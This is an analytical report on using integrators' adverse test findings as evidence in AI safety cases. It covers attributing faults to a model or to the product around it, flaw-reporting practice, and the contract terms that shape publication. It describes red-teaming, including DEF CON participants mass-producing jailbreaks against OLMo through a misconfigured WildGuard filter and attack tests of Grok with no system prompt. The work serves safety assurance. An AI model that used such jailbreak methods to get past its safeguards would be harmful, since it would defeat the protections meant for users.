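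Anyone who writes a safety case must respond to its defeaters. In Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues use, the writer investigates each defeater and either refutes it or accepts it. Accepting a defeater makes the claim it challenges unsupported, or false if the defeater contradicts the claim exactly. The claim is also unsupported if the investigation reaches no result. Every claim above it in the argument then becomes unsupported too, including the claim that the system is safe. A writer who ignores an adverse finding therefore cannot keep making the original claim.

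The author can try to rebut the finding, perhaps by showing that the tester misread the output. If that fails, the author can narrow the claim to exclude the use or settings in which the model failed, or add a safeguard and test again, as the GOV.UK Chat team did with its filter. Any remaining doubt requires a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm would be, and somebody has to accept that risk explicitly.

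Narrowing the claim is easy on paper, but ASEMS lists questions about any limit on use: how the people who need to know about it will hear of it, who will enforce it, and whether it creates new hazards or interacts badly with other limits. If a developer's terms forbid medical use but nothing in the model enforces that limit, the question about enforcement is still unanswered.

Saying that a safety claim is unsupported is a weaker verdict than saying that the system is unsafe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about open defeaters, or unresolved doubts, which show where the case needs more evidence or argument but do not mean that it will fail. A single finding can still greatly reduce confidence in the case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a small argument with seven necessary, independent components needs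 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If an adverse finding cuts confidence in one component to 80%, the overall figure falls to about 77%. Barrett and colleagues are sceptical that anyone can estimate such numbers credibly for an advanced AI system, so the example is more useful for showing how doubts add up than for scoring findings.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety cases for relying too heavily on tests of the finished model. Such a case amounts to the claim that the model is safe because the developer could not find a problem with it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. The figures for clean tests support this criticism. A case that rests mainly on a few hundred passed tests has little other evidence to support it when an integrator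 finds a failure.

Outsiders are useful here because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and recommend challengers from outside the company with opposing biases. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) likewise quotes the view that a systematic search for defeaters can counteract confirmation bias. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in a case depends on the number and severity of the defeaters its writers have considered and dealt with, and they keep a record of each one.

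An integrator has no particular reason to defend the developer's claims, and it usually wants its own product to work. A failure it reports is somewhat more credible because the report is bad news for the integrator too. This reasoning does not apply to a firm that sells a competing model or wants publicity.

### The DEF CON exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to collect this sort of challenge from the public. In August 2024, organisers invited attendees at the DEF CON hacking conference to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo ran alongside WildGuard, a second model that filters harmful requests and answers. Over two days, 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports, winning $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

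Nobody can show that a model violates its intended purpose unless the developer has stated that purpose. The organisers therefore wrote a new model card (the public document that describes a model) that combined OLMo's benchmark results with statements of what it was for. They deliberately made the claims too ambitious, such as the claim that OLMo supported all common uses of language models. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes judged whether each report was significant, whether it had enough evidence, and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation. In safety-case terms, the model card supplied the claims and the hackers looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt those claims. Because the organisers chose claims no model could meet, the number of successful reports does not measure how safe OLMo was.

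The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review because the flaw was not significant. Usually the report gave a single example of a known type of failure. The panel thought one bad answer might point to a systematic problem or might just reflect how the tester had sampled. On the first day, it introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for demonstrating systematic failure. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the safeguards, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers seek evidence of systematic failure but keep some limited recognition for single examples. Without it, participants might have given up before they learned to produce anything better.

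The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the tests the model passed. When the panel checked some of these records, it found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Ordinary integrators' findings rarely come with a complete log, which makes them much harder to check.

The panel also found a mistake in how the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. A stricter setup would have guaranteed a refusal. The mistake made jailbreaks easier, and many reports reflected it. The participants could not have known this, because they had no access to the details of the setup.

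### The case for counting adverse findings, and objections to it

The argument for treating integrators' failures as safety evidence has four premises:

- People use the model, or are likely to use it, in the way that the integrator tested.
- The integrator's record is good enough to establish that the failure happened.
- The finding still applies to a model in use.
- The failure could harm somebody who relied on the model.

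If all four premises hold, the finding is a reason to doubt any claim that the model is safe in that use, and whoever makes the claim ought to respond to it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

Developers can object that the use was unsupported. OpenAI had advised against using GPT-3 for diagnosis, so Nabla's diagnostic failures refuted nothing that OpenAI had claimed. A model that is perfectly safe for drafting emails may be as likely to miss a blood clot as one that is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the missed clot is irrelevant to whether the model is safe for emails. (The suicide exchange is harder to dismiss on this ground, because a user of almost any chatbot may mention suicide.)

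The objection is right about what such a finding refutes, but the finding is still evidence about the unsupported use, and other people need that evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) says that whoever builds a component into a larger system needs information to assess the overall risk, which could include how the component fails and any constraints on its use. A developer's general warning about high-stakes uses states a constraint but doesn't describe the failures. ASEMS also lists use beyond the original design intent as a change that should prompt a revision of the safety case. If a developer knows that many customers ignore a restriction, the restriction is a poor reason to dismiss those customers' findings.

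The boundary of supported use is often unclear. At DEF CON, a policy researcher noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as endorsing legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The Allen Institute had ruled out this use, but in a document that participants had not seen. The panel accepted the report and added the exclusion to the model card. McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which a developer permits everything and then forbids uses that turn out to be unsafe. Such a developer needs findings from at or beyond the edge of its supported uses to know what to forbid. The objection that a failure fell outside supported use is much stronger when a developer lists the permitted uses and trains its model to refuse the rest.

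Another objection is that unskilled testers could waste a lot of a developer's time. A bank's software team, for example, may write ambiguous questions, grade them badly or forget to record the settings. The DEF CON results give this objection some support, since even experienced hackers mostly submitted reports that the panel sent back. But showing that a failure happened takes little expertise in AI safety. A complete transcript, the settings and a successful rerun are enough, and the developer can do the rerun itself.

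Testers can also learn. One security engineer at DEF CON began by submitting single jailbreaks and grew frustrated when the panel rejected them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic demonstrations and won $2,350, including a prize for the best body of work. The expertise needed also depends on the failure. A cardiologist is better placed than an AI researcher to recognise a missed clot, and the DEF CON panel itself had to consult legal experts. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use. ASEMS, which counts subject-matter experts as specialists, requires a project that rejects specialist advice to justify the decision with clear evidence. Under a similar rule, AI developers could still reject poor reports but would have to give reasons.

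Another objection is that test failures go out of date, because developers replace their models every few months and a failure in one version may not occur in the next. This is the strongest of the four objections, and it is close to decisive for claims about failure rates, because a new model has a new failure rate. But it applies equally to good results. Under ASEMS, a contractor that relies on data from earlier use should show that the data apply to the updated system. A developer that discards old failures should therefore also discard old passes, including any that its safety case still cites.

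A finding about an old model is most useful as a test to rerun on the new one. If the integrator kept its prompts and settings, the developer can do this in an afternoon. It should vary the wording, since the new model may have learned the original prompts in training, and run enough trials that seeing no failures would be unlikely if the problem remained. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the DEF CON reports in this way. The finding still applies directly to any product that runs the old model.

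The last objection is that a model can fail at a task without being dangerous. When GPT-3 offered Nabla's mock patient an appointment that was too late, the mistake showed incompetence, and a safety record that included every such mistake would be useless. Many of the failures that integrators find are similar. For example, an agent that cannot finish a sales task mostly wastes its owner's time.

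But some task failures cause harm even without an attacker or forbidden content. McGregor and colleagues point to two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a language model had made up. The models had done a research task badly, and this harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts because the false citations looked real and the lawyers relied on them. An integrator that reports a task failure should therefore explain who would have relied on the output and whether they could have spotted the mistake. For example, a patient would notice a wrong appointment time and could ask for another, but even a doctor may miss a wrong drug dose.

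## Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the product

When an integrator tells a developer that its product gave a wrong drug dose, the developer will probably ask whether the model or the integrator's own software caused the error. Attribution means deciding whether a failure comes from the model, from the product built around it, or from both.

Faults in the model and faults in the product are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends three times the right dose for a child. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, may encode wrong information about dosing. A high temperature setting may have let through an unlikely answer. The prompt may have required such a short reply that the model skipped a calculation. The search system may have fetched the page for adults, or a calculator tool may have mixed up pounds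 and kilograms. Perhaps nobody added a filter to block impossible doses. Several of these faults may have occurred together.

Neither the integrator nor the developer is well placed to tell alone whether a failure comes from the model or the product, because the integrator cannot inspect the model and the developer has usually never seen the integrator's software.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

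Some researchers doubt that a model can be safe or unsafe by itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a safety question means little until somebody specifies the context. In one of their examples, a phishing email only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

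Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They write that "studying models makes sense" when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice, and they mention an investigation in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly. Wrong drug doses and missed diagnoses are failures of this kind, so an integrator that finds them may have learned something about the model as well as its own product.

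*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. A failure that recurs across products is a further reason to look at the model. If the same model misreads dose tables in chatbots run by a pharmacy, a hospital and an insurer, each with its own prompts and documents, the model is a more likely cause than three unrelated software faults, unless the products share something else, such as search software.

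*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar divide between two professions. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who work on the most advanced AI models usually set the application aside and study, for instance, a model's ability to evade human control.

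The two views are compatible if attributing a fault to a model means only that the model tends to produce it, and whether the fault is dangerous is a separate question. A model can tend to misread dose tables even if one product's checks make that tendency harmless.

Researchers can measure how much a product changes a model's tendencies. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety tests, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, software that organises one or more calls to a model into a final answer. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and merges the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with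 15.1% for the choice of test.

Those averages suggest that behaviour seen in a bare model often carries over into a product, but they hide large effects on individual models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. An integrator therefore can't apply a standard correction for its software and has to test that software with the model it uses.

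Gringras traced part of the map-reduce effect to the splitting step. The tests were mostly multiple-choice, and this step dropped the answer options, so the model answered the parts as open questions. On three of the five tests that Gringras compared in both formats, the change in format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. Anyone who saw only the final scores might have blamed the model for a fault in the software. The study used simple scaffolds built for the purpose, so the effects in commercial products could be larger or smaller.

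### Faults that no single component causes

A failure is harder still to attribute when every component works as its maker intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that most evaluations test either the foundation model alone or the finished application without looking inside it. Testing the model alone can miss what happens when components interact, while testing the finished application may reveal a failure without showing its cause. The paper proposes that auditors study the "cascade", or how each component's output changes what the next one does.

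Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate AI service from another firm classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. The language model then writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the company receives a formal report about somebody who may only have had a bad afternoon. A tester who saw only the reply would probably blame the language model, but a different model given the same crisis plan might well write a similar reply.

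Neumann and Singh name three features of AI supply chains that make it hard to tell whether a fault lies in the model or the product. Components interact, so a fault may come from their combination. Each company sees only the parts it manages, and publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this because the software around the model can remain hidden. The chain can also change from one request to the next, especially when an AI agent chooses its own tools.

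The paper makes a conceptual argument with a hypothetical example and doesn't measure how often such faults occur. Gringras's missing answer options are a measured case, though a simple one. They also show that someone who can inspect every step can find the cause. An integrator can usually inspect everything except the model.

### A procedure for attribution

The following six steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

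1. Reproduce the failure. Send the logged input through the same product again, with the same retrieved text and the same version of the model. If the failure never recurs, it may have been a rare event, or something may have changed since. The original log still supports the claim that the system can fail in this way.
2. Repeat it at fixed settings, often enough to estimate a rate. Use the product's normal temperature first and then 0, at which the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. A failure that persists at 0 is the model's default answer to that input. If it appears only at high temperatures, lowering the temperature may make it rare.
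3. Strip away the product's additions one at a time, then in pairs. If the failure stops when one addition goes, that addition is at least part of the cause. If it continues until only the model and the question are left, the model can produce it unaided. Anything the model needs for the task, such as a reference text, should be replaced with a correct copy, since taking it away would test the model's memory instead.
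4. Swap in another model and leave everything else alone. If the second model fails just as often, the product or the task itself is the likelier cause. If it rarely fails, the first model has a weakness that the second lacks. A prompt tuned for the first model may put the second at a disadvantage, so a bad result for the second is less informative than a good one.
5. Test other versions of the first model. A failure that starts with one version points to something the developer changed. One that runs through every version is a long-standing weakness, and one that has gone from the newest version matters mainly to products still on an old one.
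6. Ask another integrator to reproduce the failure in its own software. If it succeeds, an overlooked detail of the first product is a much less likely explanation. If it fails, there may be such a detail, or the second product may use the model differently.

The fifth step depends on knowing which model answered. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the study was meant to test Gemini 3 Pro.

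### A wrong dose, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy chain is testing an assistant for its pharmacists, built on model A. The chain's reference book lists some children's medicines in a table headed "total daily dose, to be given in three parts". The entry for one antibiotic is 30 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 20 kg child needs 600 mg a day, given as three doses of 200 mg. In a test, the assistant recommends 600 mg three times a day for such a child.

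The team repeats the question 20 times at the product's temperature of 0.7 and gets the wrong dose 16 times. At a temperature of 0, it gets the wrong dose all 20 times. Randomness is therefore not the cause, and it may have prevented the error in a few answers. To find out whether the problem extends beyond one question, the team writes 200 questions about medicines in the same table and runs each once at a temperature of 0 in several set-ups.

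| Model | Set-up | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full product | 150 |
| A | Full product without the instruction to answer in one sentence | 146 |
| A | Full product with the table's heading restored | 24 |
| A | Both changes | 3 |
| B | Full product | 152 |
| B | Full product with the heading restored | 2 |
| A, previous version | Full product with the heading restored | 4 |
| A, newest version | Full product with the heading restored | 21 |
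| A | A hospital's own software, with the heading and a one-sentence limit | 19 |

The search system cuts the table into rows and loses the heading, so Model A receives "30 mg per kg" with no sign that this is a daily total. Restoring the heading reduces the errors from 150 to 24. Model B makes 152 errors in the full product, which confirms that the missing heading would mislead other models too.

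The remaining 24 errors have a different cause. Model B makes only two errors under the same conditions, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Model A's errors almost disappear when the team also removes the instruction to answer in one sentence, presumably because the model then works out the division before it gives a dose. Many products, including the hospital's, ask for short answers, so others could run into the same weakness. The previous version of Model A made only four errors, so the developer probably introduced the problem in an update, and the newest version still has it.

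The one-sentence instruction matters only when the model can read the heading. Removing the instruction from the full product, where the heading is missing, made almost no difference, so a team that ran only that test would have called the instruction harmless. If the team restores the heading first, that removes 126 of the 150 errors, and dropping the instruction removes another 21. In the opposite order, dropping the instruction removes four and restoring the heading removes 143. Because the effect of each change depends on the order, the team cannot assign each cause a fixed share of the errors. It is more useful to list the conditions under which the model fails.

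The pharmacy chain should repair its search system and report the remaining errors to the developer, much as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a vulnerable component to whoever maintains it. It could report that, when told to answer in one sentence, model A treated a daily total as a single dose in 24 of 200 questions (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 17%), compared with three errors without the instruction. The chain could also add a filter that rejects any dose above the book's maximum. This would protect its own patients from many errors of both kinds, but the hospital's patients would still be at risk.

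### Applying the procedure to Nabla and the GSA

Nabla's trial of GPT-3 partly completed the second step by comparing answers at temperatures of 0.9 and 0. But Riera and colleagues describe the input at 0 only as "similar", so the wording may have differed too, and that alone could have changed the answer. The consistent answer they got at 0 also isn't necessarily correct, because a model can keep repeating the same mistake at that temperature.

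The temperature result matters most for the suicide exchange. If Nabla ran that conversation at 0.9, "I think you should" may have been an improbable reply that a lower setting would have made rare. At 0, it would have been the model's default reply. The model is partly at fault in both cases, because GPT-3 gave the reply some probability, but the risk to a product would be very different. Nabla's set-up had little software around the model, so the fault is more likely to lie in the model than it would be in a finished product. The obvious next steps would have been to repeat the conversation at several temperatures and with differently worded prompts. Comparing GPT-3 with another language model would have helped too, though in 2020 no other model was quite like it.

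The General Services Administration went further with Grok by comparing the model with and without a system prompt, which is a version of the third step. If the "unguarded configurations" in the report that The Wall Street Journal quoted were runs without a prompt, the finding is mainly about the model, because little else could have caused the failures.

A test by the security firm SplxAI suggests how much difference safeguards can make. In July 2025, the firm put Grok 4 through more than 1,000 attack scenarios, as reported in CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake*. Grok scored 0.42% for safety with no system prompt, and 98% with a light prompt of the kind an ordinary software company might write. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did badly without a system prompt, though much better than Grok, scoring 18%. SplxAI has a tool for strengthening prompts,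 so it has some interest in showing that prompts matter.

The wide gap between guarded and unguarded scores makes it more plausible that the GSA's approval in 2025 and its warning in 2026 concerned different set-ups. But the gap doesn't rule out a fault in the model, because the model's underlying behaviour would appear if an integrator forgot the prompt or an attacker found a way around it.

How a tester gets access to the model may also matter. Zach Whitman of the GSA told FedScoop that the agency uses commercial models through cloud companies such as Microsoft. A cloud company's version of Grok may have different filters and standing instructions from the chatbot on X. To work out what caused Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, a tester would need to run the model with and without the line that somebody had apparently added to its instructions, and then give the same line to another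 developer's model. If the second model did not produce similar posts, Grok's susceptibility to the line would be part of the explanation.

### What a usable report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem, they need to know which model and version the tester used, how the tester reached it, and where the tester was, because local laws can affect how a system should behave. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several models and versions, with or without extended reasoning, used on Anthropic's website, through its interface for programmers (the API), or inside another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor.

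Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit tested seven chatbots on questions about how to vote, and about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. According to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the website. A tester who had used only the developer interface could not have answered the objection this way.

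To let somebody else carry out the attribution procedure, a report needs at least:

- the model's exact version and the date of the test
- the access route and location
- the settings, including temperature and any reasoning mode
- the complete input, with the system prompt, retrieved text, tool results and user's message
- the raw output and the method of grading it
- the number of trials and failures, and how the tester chose the cases
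- any components that the tester removed or swapped, with the results

Some of these items will be unavailable, and the report should say so when they are. GPT-5.2, for example, does not let users set the temperature. The report should include the raw output even if it gives a score, because scoring software can have faults of its own. In Gringras's side experiment with commercial scaffolds, an error in the code that extracted the answers produced an apparent gap of 48 percentage points. Gringras found the error only by comparing individual responses with their scores.

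The complete input is usually the hardest item to get. An integrator doesn't own the model, so its prompts and documents may be most of what distinguishes its product from a competitor's, and the developer receiving the report may sell a rival product. Real transcripts can contain customers' details, and the retrieved text may belong to a publisher. Disclosure can also create a safety problem. Neumann and Singh point out that someone who reads a product's safety instructions can design a jailbreak to get around them. They suggest selective or controlled disclosure, which might mean giving the developer the full prompt in confidence and not publishing it. Developers also keep some details secret. If a developer changes a filter or a hidden instruction without announcing it, an integrator may be unable to reproduce its own result even after recording every detail it can see.

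Stripping away the product's additions can remove much of this difficulty. By the end of the procedure, the pharmacy chain can trigger the fault with a table heading, one row of figures, a question and an instruction to answer in one sentence. It can then replace the real medicine with an invented one, check that the model still fails, and send the developer a report that contains none of the chain's prompt or documents. If removing the confidential material makes the failure disappear, that material is probably part of the cause, and the developer will have trouble investigating without it.

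## Why integrators publish some findings and keep others private

The pharmacy chain in the dosing example could publish its finding without revealing its product, but it may decide not to. Publishing would take staff time, help its competitors and mean criticising a supplier it depends on.

### What an integrator gains by publishing

One reward for publishing is attention. Nabla had no GPT-3 product to sell in 2020, but its trial of the model got coverage in the international technology press. Publishing the trial also let Nabla present itself as a company that tests a chatbot before patients use it, a useful reputation for a firm that sells to doctors.

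Companies also publish to build a technical reputation. GitHub's accounts of how it tests models show potential customers and recruits that its engineers are careful. Salesforce's researchers, like others, need publications for their careers. Salesforce also sells AI agents for the kind of work that CRMArena-Pro tests, so evidence that ordinary agents perform poorly at this work may help it make the case for its own agents.

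A company can also gain by warning customers off a rival. If a law firm's assistant runs on model A and its main competitor's runs on model B, the firm benefits when people learn that model B invents court cases.

Public bodies have duties of openness that private companies lack. The British government expects its departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, as DSIT did for GOV.UK Chat. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The version of OpenAI's services agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA) approved in April 2026 acknowledges this law, but the agency must give OpenAI a chance to object before it releases the company's confidential information. Agencies can also withhold internal advice that preceded a decision. These duties therefore don't guarantee that an adverse finding becomes public, and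 the GSA's report on Grok did so through a leak.

Finally, publication can put pressure on the developer. The developer's engineers receive many private complaints, and press coverage may lead them to address one sooner. Security researchers often report a software fault privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, which gives the company time to fix the fault and a reason not to delay.

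### Who pays for a report and who benefits

Suppose that to publish its finding, the pharmacy chain would have to spend $20,000 on rerunning its tests, removing confidential material and having lawyers check the report. Fifty other companies would each save $5,000 by not having to find the fault themselves. The chain would receive none of that $250,000, and some of it would go to rival pharmacies. Each of the 50 companies is in the same position with its own findings. They face what economists call a collective-action problem, in which all of them would be better off if everyone published, but each does best by keeping its own findings private and reading the others'.

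An integrator gains more from reporting a failure privately to the developer than from publishing it, because the developer may fix the model. But the integrator benefits only if it still needs the fix. Once the GOV.UK Chat team had added its filter, a repair to the underlying model would have made much less difference to its product. An integrator that has switched to another developer's model gains nothing from the fix unless it plans to switch back.

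Developers' contracts limit their ability to notice such failures in their own logs, mostly for good privacy reasons. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement bars the company from using business customers' inputs and outputs to improve its services unless the customer agrees. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally doesn't see the inputs and outputs of customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, except for a group of "Covered Models", whose use it may review for safety. Even a developer that could read the logs would often not recognise a wrong answer, because it doesn't have the pharmacy's reference book.

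The contracts create few duties to report failures. OpenAI's customers must tell it about unauthorised access to their accounts. Government customers on its secure cloud service must also tell it about notable rises in severe abuse by users. Neither duty covers a model that gives a wrong dose when a pharmacist asks an ordinary question. If an integrator volunteers such a finding as "feedback", OpenAI may use it without paying.

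An integrator that wants to report a finding may not know where to send it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe this as a common problem for independent researchers, many of whom don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected developers. Many companies offer just an email address. Others pay for reports but often accept only security flaws, which would exclude the wrong dose.

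### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's agreement doesn't ban benchmarking (measuring a model's performance on a set of tests). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) didn't either, though Anthropic has since updated them. Both companies forbid customers to use the service to build competing AI models, but an integrator that tests a model for its own product isn't doing that.

Other clauses can still make publication risky. The "No Publicity" clause in OpenAI's agreement requires written permission before either side puts the other's name on its website or makes "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party". The clause appears in both the commercial version of May 2025 and the government version of April 2026. Read literally, it would require an integrator to get OpenAI's permission before announcing on its website that OpenAI's model had failed its tests.

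OpenAI may not intend such a broad reading. Many companies say publicly that they use its models, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a separate policy on "permitted sharing, publication, and research access". In earlier versions of that policy, OpenAI welcomed research into weaknesses and safety problems in its models. But if the policy and the agreement conflict, the government version gives priority to the agreement. A cautious lawyer would probably advise asking OpenAI before publishing, which gives it a chance to refuse or delay.

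The confidentiality clauses generally allow an integrator to disclose its transcripts. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic own the outputs they receive, and Anthropic's 2024 terms class prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. But the integrator can't disclose what the developer tells it in confidence, and OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers anything the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential. If OpenAI's engineers explained privately why a model had misread a dosing table, the integrator might have to publish the failure without the explanation.

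Red teaming carries more risk than ordinary testing. OpenAI's customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a tester tries to do with a jailbreak. The agreement normally protects customers from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but not if they break this rule. Under the commercial version, OpenAI can also suspend their access. A bank that published successful jailbreaks of its own chatbot would be providing written evidence of a breach, although OpenAI would have little to gain from punishing it for the testing and may give permission to customers that ask.

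Google has had a more direct restriction. A customer's post on Google's developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, reproduces a clause from the general terms of Google Cloud, the service through which Google sells computing and AI models to businesses. Customers could run benchmark tests, but could publish the results only if they met three conditions:

- Google had given written consent.
- The customer had given Google everything it needed to repeat the tests.
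- The customer allowed Google to test the customer's own public products and publish those results.

The first condition gives Google a veto. The second is reasonable, and a good report would meet it anyway. The third may deter a small company whose product has faults of its own. Clauses that restrict publishing test results are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, an American computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmarks without its permission.

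The forum post is undated and concerns a database, though it quotes terms for Google Cloud's services in general. In December 2025, according to its change log, Google Cloud "clarified" customers' rights to run benchmark tests. The log does not include the new wording, so an integrator that plans to publish results for a Google model should check the current clause.

### Early access

Developers often let selected customers try a model before its release. Early access lets an integrator have a product ready on launch day, when its competitors are only starting their tests. Customers with early access are also among the first outsiders who could find a serious fault while the developer can still delay the release.

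OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer early-access services "as-is" for testing and evaluation, without the indemnities (promises to cover certain legal claims) that come with finished products. They have no separate confidentiality rule for these services, so the general confidentiality clause applies, and most recipients would understand that an unreleased model's behaviour is confidential. Anthropic caps its liability for trial services at $1,000 or less. It also runs programmes that give approved customers access to particular models or features, but it shows any extra terms only to customers who are about to join, so outsiders can't check whether those terms restrict publication.

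Anthropic can also end a customer's place in an early-access programme, with whatever notice the terms require. A company that relies on early access might therefore avoid public criticism even if nobody has threatened it. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because a company that fears losing access is unlikely to say so.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) offers some evidence from a related group. It examined how six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, treated outside researchers. The developers controlled who got access, which let them favour research that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. Integrators pay for access and so have more bargaining power than most researchers, but the largest integrators also have more to lose.

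### Liability

A private record of a failure can become evidence in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Suppose the pharmacy chain launches its assistant, a child receives three times the right dose, and the family sues. A pre-launch test report describing the same error would help the family show that the chain knew about the danger. In some cases, proof that a company knew also exposes it to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

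The contracts leave much of this risk with the integrator. OpenAI's commercial customers are solely responsible for checking whether outputs are accurate and appropriate for their use. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues it over the customer's application, though the government version of the contract drops this duty. OpenAI's liability to a customer is normally limited to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's 2024 terms were narrower, and made customers cover claims about their prompts or prohibited uses.

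This is a good reason to test carefully, but it may also discourage people from writing down what they find. Opponents in a lawsuit can obtain a company's test records through discovery even if the company never published them. A company that worries about this may avoid creating a record, or test only informally, which leaves less evidence than a spreadsheet of 200 graded answers. It may instead have its lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results privileged.

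The legal risk is much smaller if the integrator acts on the finding. An integrator that drops the model has no users whom the failure could harm, and one that adds a filter and tests again can use the record to show that it took care. Fear of liability is therefore most likely to keep integrators from publishing findings about products they launched with a known fault, which are the findings the public most needs. Skipping the tests is also risky, since a court may decide that a careful company would have tested.

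### Praise at launch

Developers' launch announcements regularly include integrators' test results when the results are good. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, for example, it reported that the model scored 60% higher than GPT-4o on an internal coding benchmark at Windsurf, which makes programming tools. It also reported that Blue J, a tax research company, had found the model 53% more accurate on difficult tax questions. Both results came from the same kind of private testing that produces adverse findings.

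Anthropic's contract shows one way developers collect such praise. ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, reproduces a clause from the June 2025 version in *Publicity and Logo Use*. Customers agree to "consider in good faith" any request for joint marketing or for a quote from an executive about why they use Anthropic's services. They can refuse, and can opt out of having their name and logo used. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, the June 2025 terms were still in force in October 2026. The contract has no similar process for collecting the views of companies that tested Claude and chose something else.

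The developer writes the announcement, so it is unlikely to include a customer that tested the model and rejected it. Adverse results appear indirectly, when a developer wants to show how much a new model has improved. Windsurf's comparison implies that GPT-4o did considerably worse on the same coding tasks. But readers learn this only once a successor is on sale, and they can't tell from a relative score what the older model got wrong or whether its mistakes were dangerous.

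System cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model, are a more natural place for bad news. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. So a developer can publish an outsider's negative assessment and still launch the product. Apollo, however, was testing for deception and similar dangers and was not building a product. A developer could add a section for early customers' adverse findings, stating how many customers tested the model and which faults remained at launch. It could collect these findings through the channel it already uses to ask those customers for quotes.

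### Whether silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a version of the argument that people should treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers don't, and a seller can prove its quality at no cost. The seller with the best goods will prove it, because otherwise buyers would assume its goods are average. Buyers then lower their estimate of everyone who has stayed silent, which gives the next-best seller a reason to speak. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure.

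If buyers could read an integrator's silence as bad news, nobody would need its adverse findings. A company that tested a model and didn't praise it would have revealed that the test went badly. But buyers can only infer this if they know the company has something to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling, in which companies disclose because silence looks like bad news, can stop if outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news.

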